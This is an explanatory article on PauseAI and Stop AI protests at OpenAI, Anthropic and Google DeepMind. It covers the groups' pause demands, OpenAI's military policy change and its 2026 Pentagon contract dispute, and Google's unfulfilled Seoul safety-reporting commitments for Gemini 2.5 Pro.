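# PauseAI and Stop AI protests at the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

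## The protest groups, their aims and the first office protests of 2023

Since May 2023, activists have protested outside the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). They believe AI could end human life, and they want the companies to pause the work or give it up. Most of these protests have been small. At the earliest ones, a few people stood on a pavement with placards and leaflets. Later protests included marches, hunger strikes and blockades.

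OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, run by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Both companies are in San Francisco. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis leads from London, is Google's AI laboratory. All three build frontier models, meaning AI models that are among the most capable so far. The protesters worry mainly about the future development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual task a human can, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than humans at almost everything.

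The groups fear that people could lose control of AI. Developers train a frontier model on huge amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can yet guarantee that the result will pursue what they intended. Researchers call this problem alignment. People can correct or switch off a system that is weaker than they are, but a superintelligence might be able to stop them, and if its goals left no room for humans, everyone could die. Joseph Miller, a research engineer who took part in the first London protest, was also worried about speed (Foot, *Watch out! The robots are coming*, 2023). He expected AI at some point to begin improving itself, with each version helping to make a smarter one, so that it might go from a human pace of progress to "suddenly becoming smarter than Albert Einstein". If he is right, there may be very little time between the first clear sign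 of danger and the point where nobody can act on it, which is why the groups want to halt development before the danger is obvious.

Experts disagree about whether any of this is likely. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three "godfathers" of the technique behind modern AI, have said that AI could lead to human extinction. The third, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, firmly disagreed (Gordon, *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, 2024).

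### The extinction-risk statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Elon Musk and thousands of others signed. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

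On 30 May 2023, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, in The New York Times, put the total at more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers.

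Protesters have quoted the sentence against the companies ever since. Within a month, PauseAI (2023), the largest of the protest groups, had put it in a press release for a demonstration outside the British government's Office for AI, adding that "virtually all AI labs" had signed, although the signatories were individuals, not companies. The group was still citing admissions of risk by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive in its call for a march in February 2026.

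The sentence does not call for a pause or any other measure, an omission Fortune noted at the time. An executive can consistently think that AI might kill everyone and that his own company should keep building it, if he also thinks that the safety problem can be solved or that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. The signatures therefore do not commit anyone to stopping, but they make it hard for these three men to dismiss the protesters' fear as science fiction. They also give protesters a good deal of help in explaining extinction risk to passers-by.

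PauseAI (2023) had already used this tactic on 23 May, a week before the statement's release, when it quoted Altman's earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

### PauseAI and its rules

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch database engineer, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had co-founded Argu, an online platform for democratic participation, and was running a software firm, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. He put that job on hold because he was worried about AI. The group took its name from the March open letter, and the Future of Life Institute has since become its largest funder, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

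PauseAI's *About Us* gives the aim as pausing frontier development "until we can prove it's safe and keep it under democratic control". Meindertsma now chairs the board of the global organisation, and Maxime Fournes is its chief executive. There are also national groups in countries from Spain to Kenya, of which PauseAI US and PauseAI UK matter most for the office protests. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, a separate organisation, and directs it from Berkeley. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. Joseph Miller, who was at the first London protest, leads PauseAI UK.

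PauseAI proposes a treaty under which all members of the United Nations would set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval to release a model, and to begin any training run above a certain size. Training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4 could go ahead only if their safety "can be guaranteed". PauseAI gives one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as an example threshold for training runs. That would cover models far less powerful than GPT-4, such as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion.

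PauseAI requires protesters to accept an eight-point code of conduct. They must renounce physical and verbal aggression, treat police and bystanders with respect, obey the law, and report anyone who breaks the code. The last point, "action over doom", is a promise to talk about solutions. Elmore told Goldman that the group also vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody can associate it with extreme views.

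### No AGI and Stop AI

In early 2024, Sam Kirchner ran a small group called No AGI, which joined PauseAI in a February protest at OpenAI over military work. "We really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place," he told a reporter there, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. He preferred research on whole brain emulation, the attempt to reproduce a human brain in software, because he thought it would keep human thought "at the forefront of intelligence".

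Later that year Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of civil disobedience over abortion rights, launched No AGI's successor, Stop AI. Both had been involved in PauseAI. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men wanted to break the law as a form of protest, which PauseAI explicitly rejects. Stop AI's members later blocked OpenAI's doors, expecting to be arrested. The group describes itself as strictly nonviolent. Stop AI removed both founders in 2025, Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted a colleague. By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore.

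Stop AI demands that OpenAI shut down and that governments permanently ban AGI. In Fox 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*, one of its protesters argued that no company can show that an AI more capable than people would stay safe forever, and that "without that proof, they should never build it".

That position is conditional and, like PauseAI's, starts from the claim that nobody can show such a system to be safe. PauseAI would lift its pause once somebody could. Stop AI asks for a ban because it requires permanent safety and doubts that anyone will ever meet that standard. In practice, the two demands may be closer than the groups' names suggest, since nobody today knows how to provide the guarantee PauseAI wants either, and a pause on those terms could last for decades. The difference is clearer at the office protests, where PauseAI can ask a company's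 staff to support a pause, but Stop AI has much less to offer them because it wants the company closed.

The two groups also use risk estimates differently. Stop AI's *Next Protest At OpenAI*, an invitation to a demonstration, cites a 19% chance of extinction from a poll of 2,700 researchers, then 50% from Hinton and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Estimates that far apart mostly show that nobody knows the probability. In 2023, PauseAI used a lower figure and an analogy, asking whether readers would board an aircraft if half its engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. This argument is the stronger of the two because it needs only a modest probability. However, PauseAI overstated its evidence when it wrote that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of "the end of humanity". That week, an organiser of another protest described what appears to be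 the same survey as finding that 48% of experts saw a 10% or greater chance of human extinction or other grave threats.

### May 2023: London, San Francisco and Brussels

The first office protest took place at Google DeepMind, in Handyside Street near King's Cross station, on Friday 19 May 2023. The campaigners planned to spend the weekend outside a conference of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk, and to return to DeepMind on the evening of Monday 22 May. They called for an indefinite global moratorium on developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, whereas the open letter had asked for six months.

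The organisers hoped for up to 30 people. Foot, who covered the protest for a local newspaper, described two protesters: Miller, then 23, and Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student. They had a banner and a table with academic papers and chocolate brownies. Stewart said AI was "plausibly a bigger threat to humanity's existence than climate change", and both men stressed DeepMind was not their only target. Foot could not get a comment from DeepMind and instead quoted its website, where the company promised to act as "responsible pioneers".

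PauseAI called a three-day picket at OpenAI's headquarters on 18th Street in San Francisco, starting on Saturday 20 May. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) expresses "a lot of respect" for OpenAI's work and its people. The organisers chose the company because GPT-4 had put it in the lead, and because it had opened its models to outside software through plugins, which in their view had drastically sped up development. They wanted OpenAI to support a pause and governments to hold an international summit on AI safety. It is unknown how many people attended or whether OpenAI replied.

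PauseAI billed this picket as the first protest in history about AI safety, although the London campaigners had protested the day before. A third candidate, from the group's account of its own beginnings, is its protest at Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May. London has the earliest date of the three in PauseAI's own list of protests. Brussels may have been the first protest that Meindertsma's circle ran itself.

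Microsoft was a target because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. PauseAI also said in its press release for that day that it did not expect any company to stop voluntarily, because each would lose ground to its competitors. It argued that governments therefore had to impose the pause, and that the pause had to be international because a single government would hesitate for the same reason.

### Altman at University College London

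On Wednesday 24 May, Altman spoke at University College London during a world tour and, unusually, answered the protesters. The queue for the 985-seat hall stretched down most of a city block, past about half a dozen young men with signs. One of them accused Altman through a megaphone of having a Messiah complex, as Kahn described in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (2023). In their leaflet, the protesters told OpenAI to stop trying to build AGI.

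Stewart had helped to organise this protest too. He told Kahn that his group shared many of PauseAI's goals but had no affiliation with it, and PauseAI's list marks the event as "not officially PauseAI". The two groups evidently overlapped, since he had stood outside DeepMind under PauseAI's name a few days before. The protesters also made nearly the same demand as PauseAI, that there be no systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment".

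Inside, Altman said that a system that might lead to superintelligence deserved at least as much care as nuclear material. He called aligning a superintelligence "a technically solvable problem" and said he was "pretty happy" with how things were going. Afterwards he came out and spoke with the protesters. According to Stewart's account in The Verge's *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, they talked for about a minute about OpenAI's approach of developing more capable systems and their safeguards at the same time. "I left that conversation slightly more worried than I was before," Stewart said. He did not know what information made Altman think the approach would work.

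Altman did not deny the danger, but he thought that safety research could keep up with capability and that the benefits, especially cheaper intelligence, would "lift all of the world up". Stewart granted that this prosperous future was possible, but said there was "too much uncertainty" to leave it to chance. Neither had evidence to settle the question, because it concerned systems that did not exist.

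Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the focus on future dangers. She told The Verge that people like Altman "position accountability right out into the future", and that the discussion should be about harms already here, such as racially biased facial recognition. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student at the protest, argued that the systems should be stopped whether or not Altman was telling the truth about them. If Altman was "selling a grift", Futerman said, the systems he was hyping still had enough known harms to justify stopping them, and if he was telling the truth, the dangers were far bigger.

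### The moratorium demand in October 2023 and May 2024

In the summer of 2023 PauseAI turned its protests towards governments, demonstrating in Parliament Square on 8 June and at the Office for AI on 29 June. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* explains that the group's first goal was to get one government to hold a summit. The British government announced one within weeks of the first protests.

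Ahead of that summit, PauseAI held an international protest on 21 October 2023. The organisers' plans kept changing. *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*, a call for volunteers published the day before, listed seven locations in six countries, while the press release listed eight countries. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), from an allied group, confirms that the protests happened but gives no attendance figures.

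The demand had also changed. PauseAI's press release (2023) urged governments to ban the creation of a superintelligence, with rules that would apply before training began, since a capability is hard to contain once it exists. It made a separate, milder request of companies. PauseAI reasoned that many of their people were frightened of AI but stuck in a race, so they should "be vocal about supporting a pause in principle". Anyone who had signed a statement that AI could kill everyone should at least say that they would rather not build it if that were a real option. A company could say this without falling behind its rivals, and the 2026 campaigns for a conditional pause would build on the same idea. Matt Clifford, the British prime minister's representative for the summit, had already turned down the larger request, saying that a pause now "would be premature".

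On Monday 13 May 2024, a week before the summit in Seoul, PauseAI protested in thirteen countries. Gordon reported that about 20 people in London chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" outside the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. One of them, the freelance writer Tara Steele, said that ChatGPT had already reduced demand for work like hers, but that she had come mainly because she was worried about worse things ahead. In San Francisco, the PauseAI spokesperson Liron Shapira warned of capabilities that nobody understands or knows how to control, and said there would be "no turning back once we get there". KQED's *As OpenAI unveils big update, protesters call for pause* reported that OpenAI, which was presenting a major update, did not respond to a request for comment.

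DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) confirms that PauseAI's proposed limit on training was still GPT-4, which was by then more than a year old. A limit based on a particular model is easy to explain and check, but it quickly becomes outdated, because once companies have trained a stronger model, it prohibits something they have already done. No government or company adopted PauseAI's limit, developers went well past GPT-4, and the group's current aim refers to frontier AI in general.

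### Why the activists went to offices

PauseAI held from its first month that only governments could impose a pause, yet its first protests were at companies.

Protesting at company offices was partly a way to reach governments indirectly. Stewart told Kahn that he wanted to raise public awareness so that the public would put pressure on politicians. A later essay, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, likewise describes the group's mission as creating a worldwide constituency with enough political will for a pause. A campaign of two people and a table needs reporters to reach that many people, and a famous company attracts them. PauseAI's list of press coverage, which runs to February 2024, supports this. Of the five articles it links to particular protests, two concern Microsoft in Brussels, three concern OpenAI in San Francisco, and none concerns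 a protest at a parliament or ministry. The sample is small, however, and Time published Gordon's report on a protest at a ministry in May 2024.

Protesting at an office also gives protesters a chance to speak to staff. The London organisers planned to hand leaflets and badges to DeepMind employees and to have "respectful, cooperative conversations" with them. Some of those employees presumably shared the organisers' worry, and an engineer who shares it can raise it at work in a way that no outsider can.

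Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could decide not to train a successor to GPT-4, which no individual legislator could do, and he had said publicly what he thought the stakes were. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, believed that executives like Altman wanted to slow down but could not do so alone against their shareholders, and that public pressure on the whole sector would help them stop together. This generous view of the executives fits the courteous manner of the early pickets, but it would be hard to reconcile with Stop AI's call to close OpenAI down.

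The earliest known protest at Anthropic's offices is the hunger strike that Reichstadter began there in September 2025. PauseAI had named the company in May 2023 as one of those in the race, and Amodei had signed the same sentence as Altman and Hassabis. But none of the fifteen entries in PauseAI's list is a protest at Anthropic, and neither is any later milestone in the group's account of itself. The list stops in February 2024 and leaves out protests by other organisations, so a small picket may have gone unrecorded.

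## The demand that OpenAI give up military work

In 2023, PauseAI's requests to companies were about the race to build more capable models. After OpenAI rewrote its rules for customers in early 2024, the group made a narrower and more concrete request, which was that the company take no military clients.

### The words OpenAI deleted

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". In the new version, OpenAI told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and still banned developing or using weapons, but removed the words "military and warfare". OpenAI did not announce the change. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed it two days later, and The Decoder, an AI news site, published screenshots of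 both versions.

The change mostly affected military work that doesn't directly hurt anyone, such as writing code or processing procurement orders. A soldier who used ChatGPT for either task arguably broke the old rules but probably not the new ones. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording seemed to leave OpenAI free to "support operational infrastructures" as long as it avoided work on weapons, narrowly defined. She thought relying on that distinction would be disingenuous because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

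OpenAI gave The Intercept two explanations. Spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted principles that were "easy to remember and apply", and declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email he added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". Only the second explanation, a wish to work with the Pentagon, accounts for the removal of those particular words.

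On 16 January, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a competition for software that automatically finds and repairs security flaws (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools*, 2024). OpenAI had also held early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Makanju said the old policy had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it ruled out projects like these. She said the bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people remained. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping with the competition.

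### The protest of 12 February 2024

PauseAI US had planned a general demonstration at OpenAI before any of this came out. Elmore, who organised it, later explained that the "big ask" of a PauseAI protest is always a pause, while the "small ask" is usually something in the news, and for this one she chose the policy change. The announcement called on OpenAI to drop the Pentagon as a client and refuse all other military customers, and argued that nobody could trust a company that revised its ethical boundaries "out of convenience".

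Dozens of people from PauseAI and No AGI, which disagreed on whether anyone should ever build AGI, gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on a Monday evening as staff were leaving work. VentureBeat reported that they pleaded with the engineers to stop working on advanced AI. Elmore told the reporter that she "would be so happy if they ended their relationship with the military", and called this a really important boundary.

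OpenAI is not known to have replied to the protesters. VentureBeat's report of the evening contains no comment from the company. Felix and Makanju had explained the policy to journalists about four weeks before the protest, so they were not responding to the demand.

Elmore saw the military work as one case of a wider problem. "Self governance is not enough for these companies," she told VentureBeat, and she called for external regulation. Her other example was OpenAI's board. She said Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, and that in November it turned out that it couldn't. The board did fire him that November, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Elmore asked what such policies were for if they did not stop OpenAI from doing whatever it wanted.

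The board is much the stronger of her two examples. OpenAI had presented it as the body that could hold the chief executive to the company's mission, and it lost the first time it seriously tried. The other example concerns rules for customers, which companies often revise and few people regard as promises. Still, both examples support the modest claim that a company's limits on itself last only as long as the company wants them to, and the case for outside regulation requires little more.

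### The dispute over the message

Mikhail Samin, a protester who had his own website calling for a moratorium on AI, thought the announcement had misled people. He sent Elmore a draft of his criticism that same night, then published it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (Samin, 2024). He did not object to protesting at OpenAI. He had encouraged others to go and thought most of the signs were fine.

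Elmore's first press release wrongly said that OpenAI had changed its charter, the document that states its mission and principles. This was a far more serious accusation than saying it had changed a usage policy. Elmore wrote that she was horrified when she noticed the mistake and spent hours tracking down every place she had made it. Samin accepted that it was an honest mistake, and his complaint was not about this error, which Elmore had already corrected.

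Samin objected to what the corrected announcement still implied. Its description of the deleted ban on "military and warfare" was followed directly by the news that OpenAI was taking the Pentagon as a client, so a reader would naturally conclude that the company had changed its rules to do fairly traditional military work. The announcement left out that the known work consisted of defensive cybersecurity and talks about suicide prevention, and that the ban on weapons remained. Samin also argued that the usage policy had only ever restricted what customers did with a public service, not OpenAI itself, so the company could have signed a separate agreement with the Pentagon at any time, even one to develop weapons.

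Samin had some evidence that people had been misled. The day after the protest he spoke to three participants who were surprised to learn what the Pentagon work was, though all three would gladly have come to a more general protest against OpenAI. His housemate had lost interest in going once they had talked through the details. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists had come because they feared that OpenAI's military work might be helping Israel. This evidence covers only a handful of people and comes entirely from Samin's own account. But his test for protest organisers, that learning more about the facts should make a person more likely to come, is sensible.

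On the usage policy, Samin was probably right about the law. A commenter who helps to run LessWrong, a related forum, pointed out that terms of service are mostly commitments users make to a company, and that his own site readily makes exceptions to its rules. Later reporting also supports his view. OpenAI employees cited by TechRadar said the Pentagon was already using OpenAI's models in 2023, while the ban was in force, through a contract with Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology.

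OpenAI itself, however, treated the old wording as relevant. A spokesperson told Army Technology that it was "not clear whether these beneficial use cases would have been allowed" under the previous policies, and Makanju had said much the same in Davos. The deleted words seem to have discouraged military work without legally preventing it. Elmore's announcement overstated what OpenAI had given up, but Samin also went too far in suggesting that the change made no difference.

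Elmore's main reply was that the details of the current projects did not matter. She wanted OpenAI to have no military clients, because even harmless work was "a foot in the door" for more. She also said that advocacy has to be short, and that she had not expected readers to assume that the work involved weapons. Samin answered that he had warned her about this on 31 January. Elmore said that she had found his criticisms confusing and had thought he was mainly arguing that cybersecurity work was harmless. She eventually conceded part of his case, writing that with more time to think she would have removed the language that accused OpenAI of hypocrisy.

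Other members of the forum were divided, though more over Samin's word "deceptive" than over the announcement. A commenter, Jason, found the text "significantly misleading" but declined to judge anyone's motives, and he suggested that Samin drop "deceptive" because it implies intent. He also argued that readers who decide both sides are spinning the facts will probably do nothing, which helps whichever side has more power. The LessWrong commenter worried that people who turned up to support a pause would be counted as supporters of some other controversial cause. Someone else called the affair a storm in a teacup.

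There is no good evidence that Elmore set out to deceive anyone, but the announcement was misleading, and lack of space is a weak excuse. In other messages about the protest, she had already noted that weapons were still off limits and asked how anyone could know that the next change wouldn't allow them. That version of her argument was clear, accurate and short enough to fit in the announcement.

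### OpenAI's defence work after the protest

Elmore's prediction proved more accurate than her press release. In December 2024, ten months after the protest, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve defences against hostile drones. In June 2025 it won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) says that OpenAI expected the department to use its models for tasks such as data analysis and cybersecurity.

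The contracts describe a broader purpose. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI each signed one with the Pentagon in July 2025, worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the contract documents, many heavily redacted, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

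Journalists had to sue partly because of the type of contract. Jack Poulson, who investigates military technology contracts, explains that the Pentagon favours "Other Transaction Agreements" for its AI work. These fall outside the normal procurement rules and are exempt from disclosure on the government's public spending website, so protesters could not read the agreements they were arguing about.

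The cybersecurity work of 2024 may not have led to the contracts of 2025. OpenAI's competitors signed the same kind of agreement at the same time, which suggests that the Pentagon, with its growing interest in AI, would have wanted to work with OpenAI anyway. But Elmore had said that the company would go further, and within eighteen months it was building prototypes for use in war.

### The Pentagon deal of February 2026

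Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to expand these agreements and use the companies' models on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and strike targets without direct human oversight. The talks collapsed, and the Trump administration said it would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Hours later, on Friday 27 February, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own deal.

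He said that the Pentagon had accepted the same two principles. The next day OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) (the administration's name for the Defense Department), which defends the agreement and includes some of its clauses. It lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, behind safety filters it controlled, and involve its own security-cleared staff.

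The contract's clauses were looser than the red lines. The Pentagon could use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition therefore applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the department writes some of those rules. OpenAI answered that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not weaken it. It added that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which a cloud-only agreement doesn't allow.

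*All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, disputes the first answer. It argues that contract law does not usually work that way and that the Pentagon can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes. The second answer is more reassuring because it depends on how OpenAI supplies the model rather than on how a lawyer reads the text. But it covers only part of the problem, because cloud software can still help people choose targets.

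The surveillance clause had a more obvious gap. It protected Americans' "private information", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the original wording did not cover data that brokers legally sell about where people go, what they read online and how they spend their money.

### Chalk on the pavement

On the evening of Saturday 28 February, chalk messages began to appear outside OpenAI's headquarters in the Mission Bay district. Snappr News' *Tech backlash grows as OpenAI faces protest over military AI ties* recorded several, including "Please don't help the government spy on Americans" and "Show the contract". Another, "OpenAI is nothing without its values", was apparently a play on "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff posted in 2023 when they were trying to get Altman reinstated.

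A handful of people came with chalk on the Monday. The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026) describes them kneeling to write "Please no legal mass surveillance" and "Change the contract please". They wrote "legal" because they were worried about surveillance that the law already permits.

A rally on Tuesday 3 March was part of QuitGPT, a campaign to boycott ChatGPT that claimed more than 2.5 million supporters online. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* put the turnout at about three dozen, and Snappr News put it at 50 to 75. The protesters chanted "1, 2, 3, 4, we don't want a robot war!" and, like the crowd in 2024, told the staff, "Quit your job!" A few people who seemed to be employees went in and out without making eye contact, while others watched from the second-floor gym. OpenAI did not respond to Platformer's request for comment.

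The protesters' reasons for coming varied. River Bellamy, a software engineer, was angry about how the Pentagon had treated Anthropic. Rick Girling, a retired teacher, disliked the power of billionaires. Perrin Milliken, who worked for a climate nonprofit, was worried about data centres' use of water and electricity. David Krueger, a computer science professor, told the crowd that AI would "kill everybody", and he hoped to build a "broad anti-AI coalition". Platformer doubted that the protesters were a coalition.

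Most of the people the reporter spoke to used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Claude. In February 2024, by contrast, PauseAI and No AGI had demanded that OpenAI take no military clients of any kind. Anthropic had its own Pentagon contract, and the military was using Claude to analyse data for strikes on Iran. Amodei's stated objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate them. Protesters who praised Anthropic as the better company were in effect asking for military AI with firmer limits, which a company could accept and still keep its contract.

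### The revised terms

OpenAI did change the contract, publishing two new clauses on the evening of Monday 2 March. The first bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second extends the ban to tracking or monitoring people with "commercially acquired" personal information, which closes the gap that Axios had described. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, use the service without a new agreement. Nobody had formally signed the new wording when Axios reported it.

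Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new terms "a significant improvement" on surveillance but said they did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The clauses also protect only Americans, and the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about incidental surveillance.

The rally cannot have caused these changes, because it took place the day after OpenAI published them. The chalk messages are a more likely cause, because they came first and Monday's asked for almost exactly what OpenAI announced that night. But Altman had to approach Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible, and agree on wording with him, so the work had probably begun before protesters wrote Monday's messages.

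OpenAI also faced far heavier pressure from elsewhere. Snappr News reported that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in one day, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. More than 900 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging their employers to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". Altman first explained the renegotiation in a message to his staff, admitting that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned despite the revision, and Futurism quotes her complaint that the company had rushed the announcement "without the guardrails defined".

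Axios attributed the change to "widespread backlash", and Nolan mentioned the chalk as one part of that backlash, but neither gave the chalk special credit. OpenAI probably made the change because it was afraid of losing staff and customers. The chalk may have helped a little by making the argument visible to employees as they came to work, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

The 2024 demand failed. In its statement on the deal, OpenAI said that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models", which amounts to a clear rejection, although the statement was not addressed to the protesters.

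OpenAI was asked to "show the contract". It published extracts but is not known to have released the whole document. The papers that The Intercept obtained in its lawsuit include an expanded version of the 2025 agreement, in which the Pentagon asks for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely turns down a request. A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, three weeks before Altman's announcement, indicates that OpenAI accepted the expanded version that day. This would be hard to reconcile with the company's later assurance that it was not supplying models with their "guardrails off".

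OpenAI denies agreeing to the phrase. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the document was an early draft and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received bears the word "draft". The government's lawyer in the case first confirmed that the document was the signed version. A few hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

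## The demand that Google DeepMind keep its Seoul safety commitments

In June 2025 PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time, without the safety reporting that Google had publicly promised governments at the AI Seoul Summit a year earlier.

### What Google promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, on 21 May 2024. Google was one of the first 16 companies to sign, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The commitments are voluntary, and no country enforces them.

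PauseAI based its case on two of the eight numbered paragraphs in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the official text. Under commitment I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models at every stage, including before deployment. They "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent third parties, a company's home government, and other bodies that government considers suitable. Under commitment VIII, companies "explain how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing the risks of their models.

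The qualifying phrases give companies a lot of discretion. "As appropriate" lets a company decide that a particular model needs no outside evaluation. "If at all" means that a company could use no outside testers and still comply with commitment VIII, though on any natural reading it would have to tell the public that it used none.

PauseAI put less emphasis on two other passages. In commitment VII, the companies promised "public transparency" about how they were carrying out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. In the introduction, they also promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. Neither passage sets a deadline. The text also does not define "deploying", and Google's defence came to depend on that word.

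A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Google that means the United States, even though DeepMind is based in London. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, therefore had no special right under the commitments to see Gemini.

Google had made similar promises before. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including the safety evaluations it had carried out. That October it accepted a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies, which also had a clause on public reporting. The White House pledge was more specific about reports, and PauseAI might have had an easier argument using that one. But PauseAI had spent its first year pressing governments to hold AI safety summits, and it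 said it wanted Google held to account partly "to maintain the legitimacy" of those summits. Britain had also co-hosted the Seoul summit, which made the pledge from that summit a natural choice for a protest in London.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, free for anyone to use, and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published nothing about safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a model card, which describes a model and its safety tests, was "forthcoming".

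The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the delay was because the release was "experimental", according to Harry Booth in TIME. She said Google had already run safety tests but wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish a model card when the finished product launched. But only days earlier Google had made the model available to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, and had written on X that it wanted to get "our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap". Doshi's policy would be reasonable for a small trial.

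On 9 April, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google's statement also did not answer Fortune's question about whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated the model. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to test, so the omission raised the question of whether it had stopped.

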